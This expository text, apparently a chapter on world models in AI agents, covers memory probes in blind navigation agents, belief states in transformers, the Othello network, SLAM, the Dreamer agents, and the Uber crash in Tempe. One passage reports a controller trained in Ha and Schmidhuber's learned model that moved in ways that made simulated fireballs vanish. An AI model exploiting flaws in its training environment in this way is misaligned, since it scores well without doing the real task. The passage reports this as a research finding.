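In 18 houses that were new to it, the blind agent reached its destination on 95.1% of trips. Another team's agent, which had a depth camera, succeeded on 94.0%. The blind agent took longer routes. On a measure that divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, and counts failed trips as zero, the blind agent averaged 62.9% and the sighted agent 83.0%. Wijmans and colleagues also tried a simple algorithm that heads straight for the destination and follows any wall it hits until it can continue. It scored only 46% on this measure, even though they specified which way it should turn at each wall.

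The agent's memory consists of 3,072 numbers, which the network updates at every step and resets before each trip. Without this memory, the agent almost never succeeded. When the researchers limited the memory to the most recent steps, performance improved with a longer memory until it covered about a thousand steps, or roughly 89 metres of walking. The agent hadn't trained with a limited memory, which may have hurt its performance in this test, but agents trained from the start with a 256-step memory also did worse than the unrestricted one.

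The sensor already supplies the agent's position, so the agent needs memory mainly for what it has found out about the house.

A linear probe of the agent's memory could detect whether its last move had ended in a collision 98% of the time, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. This is only weak evidence of a map, because the last action and the last two positions are enough to determine whether the agent hit something.

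To check whether the agent's memory contained the layout itself, Wijmans and colleagues trained a larger network to draw a floor plan from that memory at the end of a trip, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's route. They scored each plan by dividing the open area it shared with the true floor plan by the total area marked open in either. The plans averaged 32.5%. If the true and predicted open areas were each 100 squares, they would share about 49. When the researchers led an untrained agent along the same routes and used its memory instead, the score was 12.5%, or about 22 shared squares.

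The network that drew the plans was far more complicated than a linear probe, and it had learned what houses usually look like. When the agent had walked beside one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to the first, as in a corridor. So some of each plan came from the drawing network rather than the agent. But the network had the same opportunity to learn about houses when it worked from the untrained agent's memory, so the 20-point gap must come from what training did to the agent.

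### Moving a memory to another agent

The transplant experiment follows a 1973 study in which someone carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the route. Wijmans and colleagues let a blind agent walk to its destination, copied its memory into a second blind agent at the starting point, and sent the second agent to the same destination.

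The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency, 22 points more than the first. This gap overstates the benefit of the transplant, because the second agent attempted only the trips that the first had completed. On those trips alone, the first agent would score about 66%. A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same training as the second but received either an empty memory or an untrained agent's memory of the same route. The second agent scored 13 points higher than both for efficiency and 4 points higher for success.

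The first agent's memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the destination back to the start, where repeating a list of moves wouldn't have worked. The second agent also tended to leave out excursions that roughly looped back on themselves, rather than simply retracing the first agent's route in either direction. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% of the first agent's routes included at least one such excursion. The first agent's past positions were also harder to decode from its memory if they belonged to one of these excursions, so the memory seems to have kept mostly what was useful for reaching the destination.

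Wijmans and colleagues report that the second agent also crossed parts of the house that the first had never visited. It stayed close to the first agent's route, though. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the earlier route, and 0.55 metres on return trips. The agents are 0.2 metres wide, so much of this deviation may come from cutting corners. Even cutting a corner requires some information about the room or a good guess, because the agent hasn't tested whether the floor there is clear.

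Because the researchers trained the second agent to use transplanted memories, the experiment shows only that the first agent's memory contained useful information about the house, in a form that a similar network could learn to use. The first agent may not have used that information in the same way. A more direct test would be to edit an agent's memory in the middle of a trip so that it represented an open doorway as a wall, and check whether the agent went around. Beckmann and colleagues' work on the taxi network comes closer to this, because strengthening the signal for the taxi's position made that same network's directions more accurate.

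Still, the first agent depended on its memory, and the layout was in that memory but not in the current input. The layout very likely helped the agent reach its destination.

### When the agent can see

The same method gave mixed results for agents with a depth camera. Floor plans drawn from a trained agent's memory scored slightly lower on the overlap measure than those from an untrained agent's, at 40.1% against 42.9%. On another measure, which gives equal weight to open and blocked squares, the trained agent's floor plans scored higher, at 61.8% against 53.1%.

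Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent develops a map only if training offers no easier solution. This fits Brooks's argument that a robot can use the room itself as its model. An agent with a camera can check for a wall whenever it needs to, so it gains little by remembering every wall. It may store something sparser, such as which rooms connect, and a test for floor plans would miss that. Better sensors can therefore leave an agent with less stored information about its surroundings, or at least information that is harder to find.

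Training can also store a layout in a network's fixed weights instead of its memory. When the researchers trained a blind agent in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from trip to trip, it learned nearly perfect routes and stopped following walls, but it failed on every trip in a new house. Its weights contained the routes through one building. The other agents had learned how to find out about a building while walking through it, which, unlike following stored routes, involves keeping and updating a record.

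These agents' task was also easy in other respects. Their movements and sensor readings had no errors, the floors were flat, and each memory lasted for one trip. An agent whose wheels slip would have to work out its own position as well as the layout, and mistakes about one would cause mistakes about the other.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Nobody can say exactly what an ideal agent would believe about a house after 300 blind steps, so the agent's memory cannot be checked against that ideal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, avoided this problem by using processes simple enough for them to calculate the ideal belief after every observation.

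One illustration is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who starts watching at a random moment sees the printed digits but not where the machine is in its cycle. The hidden state is whether the machine will next print the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the result of the toss. Each has a probability of one third at the start.

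Suppose the observer sees a 0. The fixed 0 would have produced it for certain, and the toss would have produced it half the time, so the fixed 0 is twice as likely to be its source. The next digit is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3, or the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also a 0, it can't be the fixed 1, so the first 0 must have come from the toss and the second must be the fixed 0. The observer can then be certain that a 1 is coming.

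The result is different if the observer sees a 1 followed by a 0. After the 1, the next digit is the toss with probability 2/3 or the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. The toss gives 0 half the time, so a 0 from the toss and the fixed 0 each have probability 1/3. The machine is therefore equally likely to print the fixed 1 or the fixed 0 next.

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the toss | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
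|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The histories 00 and 10 end in the same digit but lead to different beliefs and predictions. A system that responded only to the latest digit would treat them alike. Rows 0 and 1 are calculated from the starting row, rows 00 and 01 from row 0, and row 10 from row 1, using Kaelbling and colleagues' rule for updating a belief state with the actions left out.

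The histories 10 and 01 both leave an even chance that the next digit is a 1, so a system that predicted only the next digit could treat them as the same. But the digit after that must be a 0 following 01, while following 10 it is a 1 three times out of four. A good predictor therefore has to keep the two beliefs distinct before the difference affects any prediction.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from processes like this one, with three to five hidden states. They then looked for a linear function to turn a network's internal activity into the ideal belief. For a process with three hidden states, they found one that worked on the 64 numbers in the last layer. The ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted on a triangle, and the beliefs read from the network formed nearly the same pattern.

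A flexible enough probe might have produced the fractal by itself, so the researchers checked for this. They fitted the probe on a fifth of the data, and it still worked on the rest. They also shuffled the labels, pairing each input with another input's belief, and the pattern collapsed to a point in the middle.

Another process prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 possible ideal beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. If the network stored only that prediction, its internal activity for those beliefs should look alike. Instead, differences in the activity closely matched differences between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and poorly matched differences in the next prediction (0.31). The researchers had to combine the activity of all the network's layers to read these beliefs,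 because a probe of any single layer, including the last, would have missed most of them.

This is good evidence that the networks represented beliefs they could not have taken from the latest symbol. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use these beliefs to make predictions or to arrive at the next belief. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that the beliefs will be readable this way, since another researcher has built a transformer by hand that solves the process with three digits perfectly but doesn't encode the beliefs linearly.

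A transformer also has every earlier symbol in its input, so it can work out a belief at each step without carrying one forward. Shai and colleagues report that later work found the same patterns in recurrent networks. That result is more relevant to external awareness, because a recurrent network receives one symbol at a time and has only its memory of the earlier ones.

### Othello: a board or a set of local rules

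Shai and colleagues point out that in a game with no hidden information, the ideal belief is just the position on the board. Othello became the standard example because a network trained on lists of moves never receives the board. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, and it suggested an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't memorized the games. When they trained a network without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the total, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

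With a small nonlinear probe, they could read the contents of a square from the network with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. They then changed the network's activity so that the probe's output showed a different piece on one square, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions would have averaged 2.68 mistakes per board if the change had no effect, but they averaged 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, the mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that had only learned which moves usually go with familiar positions should have done poorly on impossible ones.

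Linear probes trained to detect whether each piece was black or white had failed on this network, with an error above 20% in every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than the piece's color.

Suppose one internal number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black piece gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so over a whole game the number has no consistent relation to black, and a linear probe for colour can't use it. When Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy reached up to 99.6%, compared with about 75% for colours. In any probing study, if a probe finds nothing, the network may still contain the information in terms that the researcher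 hasn't thought of.

Their discovery also made interventions simpler. To turn one of the opponent's pieces into the player's own, they added the direction for "mine" to the activity in each layer, which cut the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10.

They also found the first sign that the network may not always use the complete board to find legal moves. If it works out the board first and then uses it to find them, the complete board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often readable first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. For example, a network could combine "this square is empty" with "my pieces surround it" without working out the rest of the board.

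Later evidence has been mixed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. They report that the models' internal features could be matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and that different models had learned very similar features. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a board model. Their results make it unlikely that the original finding was a quirk of one network or one probe. But the dispute is mostly about whether networks rely on this board information, and finding it in seven models doesn't settle that.

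When they proposed their definition of a world model that same year, Li and colleagues described the original Othello network as having an internal board but also using "a variety of brittle heuristics". Vafa and colleagues found that retrained networks often output a wrong board whose legal moves are exactly right, which also suggests that the networks rely partly on heuristics.

These positions are compatible. Even in the second half of the game, where the shortcuts seem to operate, Nanda and colleagues could control the predictions by editing the network's representation of the board, with only 0.11 mistakes on average. The network appears to use both this representation and some shortcuts. The practical question is which one determines the prediction when they conflict, and interventions that change one square of an otherwise ordinary game can't fully answer it.

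Interventions on the Othello network show directly that it uses its record of the board, which nobody has shown as precisely for the blind navigators' maps. But the Othello network is weaker evidence of external awareness in another respect, because it receives the complete list of moves every time it makes a prediction. It has to transform this input but, unlike the navigators, never has to retain anything that the input no longer contains.

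### Looking ahead in Sokoban

The studies discussed so far concern records of the environment's current state. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, the player can see the whole board but has to consider how it will change, since a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside an agent that had learned the game without a built-in world model. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, cite that study as evidence that such agents can develop an implicit model that predicts future states.

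In this case, the input doesn't include future states. An agent that represents the pushes it is going to make has information about situations that don't exist yet, which is close to Endsley's projection. Sokoban doesn't require the separate ability to remember where an unseen box was.

### A world model recovered from learned values

Letcher and colleagues use the values an agent has learned for its actions to recover a model of how the environment changes. Many agents learn an *action value* for each combination of state, action and goal. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues as usual, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then picks the action with the highest value, without having to predict which state will come next.

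The values still constrain what the next state can be. Suppose a robot with a certain goal assigns a value of 10 to standing at an open door, 4 to standing at a closed one, and 8.2 to pushing the door. If pushing carries no other penalty and P is the probability that the door opens, then 10P + 4(1 − P) = 8.2, so P is 0.7.

One goal isn't always enough to identify the probabilities. If the door can also stick halfway, and that is worth 6, the value of 8.2 fits probabilities of 0.7, 0 and 0.3 for open, halfway and closed. It fits 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 equally well. A second goal that ranks the outcomes differently supplies a second equation, which can rule out one of these answers. Letcher and colleagues prove that when actions can have random effects anywhere in a finite environment, about as many goals as there are states will generally identify all the probabilities. When every action has a fixed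 result, a single goal is enough for almost any way of assigning rewards. An exception is a maze that rewards only reaching the exit, where the values show how far each action leaves the agent from the exit, but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to.

The method starts with a guess at the model of the environment and adjusts it until it agrees with the agent's values. This reverses ordinary training, in which the environment is fixed and the values change to fit it. Unlike Richens and colleagues' procedure, it works directly from the values and doesn't require an agent that can follow long sequences of goals.

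The main test used a simulated arm with two joints. The agent had trained on only four goals, each to bring the arm's tip to a certain point. Its action values were fairly inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new controllers entirely inside the extracted model and tested them in the original simulation. The controllers were nearly optimal at reaching a more distant point, setting the joints to particular angles and reaching particular speeds, although none of the agent's training goals had specified a speed.

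An accurate model extracted from inaccurate values might mean that the extraction method supplied some of the accuracy. A second experiment makes this more plausible. In a task where a car must rock its way up a hill, the researchers trained one agent on goals about position and another on goals about speed. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Both agents may have learned the same mistakes, or the method may have introduced them.

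The results for networks of different sizes count against the second explanation, at least as a full explanation. Agents that performed better on the arm's original goals had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and error. If the method had been supplying the model, the model's accuracy shouldn't have depended so heavily on the agent's performance.

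The new controllers show that the values contained enough information to pursue goals the agent had never trained on. The agent couldn't pursue those new goals itself because it had values only for its original four and no procedure for turning them into predictions. It used the values to choose actions, but the researchers combined the information in them into a model.

The method also assumes that the agent can see the complete state, so it recovers information about how things change but not records of what is out of view. Extending it to an agent like the blind navigator would be difficult because the same position in a house can have different values depending on which walls the agent has already found. The equations would have to cover the agent's possible memories as well as its possible locations.

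## Comparing agents built with and without explicit world models

Engineers can build a world model into an agent and measure how much worse the agent does without it. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the world model, because removing it usually removes some memory or training signal as well. The most informative comparisons change one part at a time.

### Mapping a building while moving through it

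Robots kept explicit records of their surroundings long before neural networks could learn to do so. *Simultaneous localisation and mapping*, or SLAM, means estimating a robot's position and a map of its surroundings together. Each estimate depends on the other, because the robot uses the map to work out its position and uses its position to put a newly seen wall in the right place on the map.

A robot using SLAM repeats three steps. It predicts where its last movement took it and what its sensors should read there. It compares the predicted readings with the actual ones. It then corrects its estimates of its position and the map, changing the least certain ones most.

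Suppose a robot starts at a known point in a corridor, and its laser measures a doorway 10 metres ahead with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The robot drives towards the doorway, and its wheel sensors measure 8 metres of travel with a typical error of 30 centimetres. The laser should now read 2 metres, but it reads 2.3. The wheels may have slipped, or either laser reading may be off. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) divides the 30-centimetre discrepancy in proportion to the squares of the typical errors, which are in the ratio 9:1:1 for the wheels, the first laser reading and the second. It moves the robot's estimated position back 25 centimetres, moves the doorway 3 centimetres further away, and attributes the remaining 3 centimetres to the latest reading. The typical error in the robot's position falls from 30 centimetres to 13.

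The errors in the two estimates are now linked. If a sign on the wall shows that the robot is 10 centimetres further along the corridor than it had estimated, it should also move its estimate of the doorway's position about 5 centimetres further along, even if its laser no longer points at the doorway. Similarly, a robot that recognizes a place it visited earlier can correct the positions of all the rooms it passed in between. This is a clear case of external awareness, because new readings correct the record of things the robot isn't sensing.

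A robot without a map would have to estimate its position from its wheel rotations alone. If every 8 metres added an independent error of 30 centimetres, its typical error after 200 metres would be 1.5 metres, enough to miss a doorway.

Basic SLAM systems treat everything except the robot as stationary. They have a detailed record of the surroundings and a model of the robot's movement, but no model of how doors open or people walk. Engineers write the rules for prediction and correction by hand.

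### How a learned world model works

A learned world model goes through a similar cycle, but training determines what it records and how it predicts. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) compares its model to a Kalman filter, a standard method for calculations like the one in the doorway example.

A network encodes the camera image as a short list of numbers. It combines these with what it kept from the previous step and with the last action to produce an updated *latent state*. The network can then predict the next latent state for any action without another image. An agent can use these predictions to compare plans or to practise as if it were in the real environment.

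In the Dreamer agents, a series that grew out of this work, the memory *h* follows the rule

h(now) = f( h(before), z(before), a(before) )

where *a* is an action and *z* is information about a single moment. The network estimates the current *z* twice, once from *h* alone and once from *h* together with the new image. Training brings the two estimates closer together. When the door robot turns back from the wall, for example, the first estimate can match the second only if *h* has kept information about the door. Training to predict therefore gives the network a reason to remember things that are out of view.

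### Driving and dodging inside a model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent that played a car-racing game. One network compressed each image into 32 numbers, a second network with a memory predicted the next 32, and a very simple controller chose the actions. When the controller received only the current image's numbers, it averaged 632 points and wobbled on corners. It averaged 906 points when it also received the second network's memory, above the 900 required to solve the game.

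This is a large gain, but prediction may not account for all of it. The memory also contained information from earlier images, and it made the controller larger. Giving the controller without memory an extra layer raised its score to 788. A stricter test would have given the controller the memory of a network that was not trained to predict anything.

In a second game, monsters shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions and then tested it in the real game. They could adjust how random the predictions were.

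| Randomness of the model | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest setting, the monsters in the model never fired, so the controller learned nothing useful and did slightly worse in the real game than random movement, which scored 210. In earlier experiments, the controller had learned to move in ways that made fireballs in the model vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this as "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

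Training inside a model rewards whatever scores well there, including behaviour that works only because the model is wrong. An agent trained in the real game can't exploit such errors. Making the model's predictions more random helped because it stopped tricks that relied on one exact prediction from working.

### From PlaNet to Dreamer 4

PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues' 2018 agent, makes a new plan at every step. It simulates 1,000 sequences of 12 actions in its world model, keeps the 100 with the highest predicted reward, and generates new sequences similar to those. After ten rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan, receives the next image and starts again.

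PlaNet's latent state has a part that carries memory forward and a random part that allows for several possible outcomes. Hafner and colleagues removed each part in turn and found that both mattered on all six of their simulated control tasks, one of which uses a fixed camera that can lose sight of the cart the agent controls. Without the random part, the agent didn't learn at all. One reason may be that images don't show everything about how a task starts, so an agent that allows for only one possibility will often be wrong.

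"Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels" compared PlaNet with D4PG, an agent that learns which actions lead to reward without a separate world model. A third agent used a planner like PlaNet's, but with the exact simulator instead of a learned model.

| Agent | Practice episodes | Cart | Reacher | Cheetah | Finger | Cup | Walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | 100,000 | 862 | 967 | 524 | 985 | 980 | 968 | 881 |
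| PlaNet | 1,000 | 821 | 832 | 662 | 700 | 930 | 951 | 816 |
| Planner with exact simulator | 0 | 850 | 964 | 656 | 825 | 993 | 994 | 880 |

Even with a perfect model, planning did no better on average than D4PG after enough practice. A planner that looked more than 12 steps ahead might have done better. The main benefit of PlaNet's learned model was that PlaNet came fairly close to D4PG with a hundredth of the practice.

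*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer agent, which uses its world model's predictions to train one network to choose actions and another to estimate later reward. PlaNet uses the same type of world model but searches for a plan at every step. On 20 tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 and PlaNet 332, a gap that probably comes from how they use the model. D4PG averaged 786 after 20 times as many steps as Dreamer. When the researchers removed the estimate of later reward, Dreamer's results depended much more on how many steps ahead it predicted.

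According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the second version of Dreamer changed the form of the latent state and played Atari games, and changes in the third let the same settings work across very different tasks. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks. Given five images of a maze and a list of actions, its model could predict the next 45 images. They also tested DreamerV3 in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them, using a version with easier digging. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond without human examples, while none of the other agents in the comparison found one.

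The DreamerV3 paper also tested what its world model learned from, by stopping either the images or the rewards from shaping the latent state on 14 tasks. Performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct the images, so the agent learned most of what it needed to know about its surroundings by predicting what it would see, and relatively little by learning what earned a reward. The experiment changed how the world model learned but didn't remove the model.

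The latest version, Dreamer 4, is a different agent from the one labelled Dreamer 4 in Voudouris and colleagues' tests with hidden rewards. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without letting it play the game. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised inside its own predictions. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and got a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model for images and text, which learned only by imitation, made the pickaxe 11% of the time and never got a diamond.

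Hafner and colleagues separated two benefits of the world model. A version of Dreamer 4 that imitated players but never practised inside the model's predictions did better than the Gemma agent, so learning to predict video had also made the network better at choosing actions. Practice inside the predictions improved the results further, especially for the items hardest to get. This second comparison nearly isolates the effect of practice, since both versions started from the same network and learned from the same recordings.

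An experienced person takes about 20 minutes to get a diamond in Minecraft, but Dreamer 4's network receives only the last 9.6 seconds of play. It could manage with so little memory partly because the researchers gave it a fixed series of intermediate tasks, and because the screen shows many of the items it is carrying. Its success is therefore good evidence that it has a model of how the game works, but weak evidence that it can keep a record of its surroundings for long.

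### Predicting pixels or features

A model that predicts images has to predict shadows and textures that make no difference to the task. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that this wastes capacity, and that the model should predict more abstract features instead. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels shouldn't be the goal, but points out that trying to reconstruct an image from a compressed representation is a good way to find out what the representation has lost.

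*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta system that follows LeCun's approach. The system first learned from internet video by predicting the features of missing parts. The researchers then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the arm's movements would change those features.

A person gives the arm a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system searches for a series of movements whose predicted features most closely match the picture's, makes the first movement, then looks again and replans. In three tests in laboratories absent from its training data, it brought the arm to within 4 centimetres of a target position.

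Predicting features is also much faster than generating images. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives a planning time of about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes for a system that generates images. V-JEPA 2 needed up to 18 actions, or about five minutes of planning, to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. At four minutes per action, the same task would take more than an hour. The researchers made this task easier by supplying two intermediate pictures and deciding when the system should move on to the next one.

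*Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a later experiment in which a newer version of V-JEPA 2 succeeded at 35.2% of a set of robot-arm tasks. A better predictor, with the same features and the same way of comparing them with the goal, raised this to 58.3%. Slot-JEPA, which organizes its predictions around objects, succeeded at 86.1%. The second result is the most useful for judging world models, because it shows how much better predictions alone can improve planning.

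On real robots, *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that success generally rose with the size of the feature-predicting model and fell as tasks became harder. Every size succeeded at least occasionally on all three tasks. The researchers also tested π0.5, which maps images and instructions directly to actions. It picked up an object and placed it elsewhere in 53% of attempts but never succeeded at the task that required only lifting. Since placing an object elsewhere normally involves lifting it, the zero is probably due more to how the researchers specified or scored the task than to an inability to lift.

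These experiments are a weak test of memory. In the V-JEPA 2 tests, a fixed camera kept most of the relevant scene in view. V-JEPA 2 also predicts one future at a time, so it can't directly represent an 85% chance that a door is closed. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a version that predicts several possible futures, but researchers have studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

### Whether a generated world persists

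Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates video that responds as a user moves through the scene. The scene can look like a place that continues to exist when it is off camera. A user can test whether a generator keeps track of such a place by building something, looking away and then looking back.

Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside several generators trained on Minecraft, including building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from objects and back. Dreamer 4's generator handled 14 of the tasks correctly. The larger version of another generator, Oasis, handled five, while its smaller version and a third generator, Lucid, handled none. After the player placed a few blocks, the larger version of Oasis often added big structures that the player hadn't built. It seems to have followed what usually appears in Minecraft videos instead of what this player had done.

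The researchers left out Genie 3 because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. They say that generators like it still struggle with the precise physics of objects. This is an informed opinion, since they work at Google DeepMind, which built Genie 3, but it isn't a test result.

Dreamer 4 can use 9.6 seconds of earlier video, six times the maximum for the other Minecraft generators (1.6 seconds), but still much less than the minute the door robot spends facing the wall. A SLAM map keeps a doorway in place however long the robot looks away. Even within a scene, Dreamer 4 sometimes turns items in the player's inventory into something else.

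Reproducing the same scene would also not show that a generator tracks what happens out of view. A furnace in Minecraft takes ten seconds to smelt a piece of iron ore. If a player loads the furnace, walks off for ten seconds and opens it again, a generator that has only stored the old image will show ore, while one that has updated its record will show iron.

Dreamer 4 seems to have learned some general rules about what actions do. Hafner and colleagues trained one version on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds, but gave it the players' actions for only one. On a measure of how closely its predictions matched real video from the other two, those actions helped 76% as much as having all the actions. The other two worlds look very different from the first and contain different blocks, so it can't have simply memorized what each action did in each scene.

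Showing that a generator has learned real physical laws is much harder. Minecraft has simple rules, and a model can also predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues' model predicted orbits accurately but produced nonsensical formulas for gravity. Realistic video is even weaker evidence, because people can easily miss a change in an object's weight or speed.

### Strong agents without a separate world model

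D4PG, π0.5 and the agent built on Gemma 3 have no separate part that predicts what will happen next, but we can't infer from this what they learned. The blind navigators in Wijmans and colleagues' experiments and the Sokoban agent also lacked such a part, yet the navigators' memories contained rough floor plans and the Sokoban agent represented pushes it hadn't made yet.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains how closely the two designs are related. Given what an agent has seen and done so far, the probability of an action and its result can be written as

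P(action, result) = P(action) × P(result, given the action)

An agent's policy is the first factor on the right, and a world model is the second. A network can learn either factor or both, and the same internal information may help with each. Zhu accordingly writes that good decisions "often" require a policy to implicitly capture relevant parts of the environment.

Building in a world model doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the right things. The DreamerV3 agents that Voudouris and colleagues tested had a world model, but they usually failed to find rewards that were out of sight.

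Comparing agents with and without a world-model component measures the benefit of building and training that component. The agent without it may still have information about its environment, and may even have learned a world model. To find out whether it has learned one, researchers need the same probes, interventions and behavioural tests that they would use on any other network.

### When an explicit model is worth the cost

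The strongest argument for an explicit model is that real experience is often slow, expensive or dangerous to collect. If each practice episode took a physical robot one minute, PlaNet's 1,000 episodes would take about 17 hours, while D4PG's 100,000 would take more than two months. Dreamer 4 needed no practice in the real game, which would matter even more for a robot that could injure someone while learning.

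There is also a good case for an explicit world model when important facts are out of view, but an agent may need only the memory and not the predictions. The blind navigators, for example, learned to remember walls through training to reach their destinations. Explicit prediction is more valuable when rewards are too rare to teach an agent what to remember, because the agent can still learn from predicting each new image.

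On long tasks, the benefit of a world model also depends on how the agent estimates rewards beyond the model's predictions. If each predicted step had a 1% chance of going wrong, about 85% of 16-step predictions would be free of errors, but almost no 1,000-step predictions would be. DreamerV3 predicts only 16 steps ahead in training and uses a separate estimate of later rewards, so it can pursue distant goals without predicting the distant future accurately.

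An explicit model is harder to justify when the agent can see everything it needs, has one fixed job and can easily get enough practice. Under those conditions, D4PG did as well as a planner with a perfect simulator, and Brooks's robots got around offices with much simpler control systems. Planning can also be too slow. A robot arm that needs 16 seconds to choose each movement can't catch a falling cup. Dreamer agents avoid this delay by practising in advance and then acting without a search, which moves the computing to training. DreamerV3 learned Minecraft on one graphics processor in nine days, while training Dreamer 4's models used 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialized AI chips.

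## What failures of deployed systems show

Driverless cars encounter situations that no experimenter designed. They log what their sensors detected, how their software interpreted it and what they did next, so investigators can compare the three after a crash. In several investigated cases, the sensors had detected the relevant person or signal, but the software failed to retain that information or misinterpreted it.

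### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving software, eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data.

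The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two | none |
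| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the SUV's left | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. The usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label.

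This last rule was very harmful because speed can't be calculated from a single position. Each time the system gave the woman a new label, it treated her as a new object and couldn't detect that she was moving.

She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her, and the lane widths imply that she walked roughly another 30 feet before the impact, at a little over 5 feet per second. After one second of steady tracking, a program with no label for her could have predicted from her positions alone that she would enter the SUV's lane in about 3.4 seconds, roughly a second before the SUV reached her. With 3.9 seconds left, the SUV was still 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. Even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

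The rapid switching suggests that the evidence for different labels was nearly balanced. A belief state could have assigned some probability to each label while keeping one estimate of the pedestrian's position and speed. Uber's software kept only the most likely label and discarded its information about how she was moving when that label changed.

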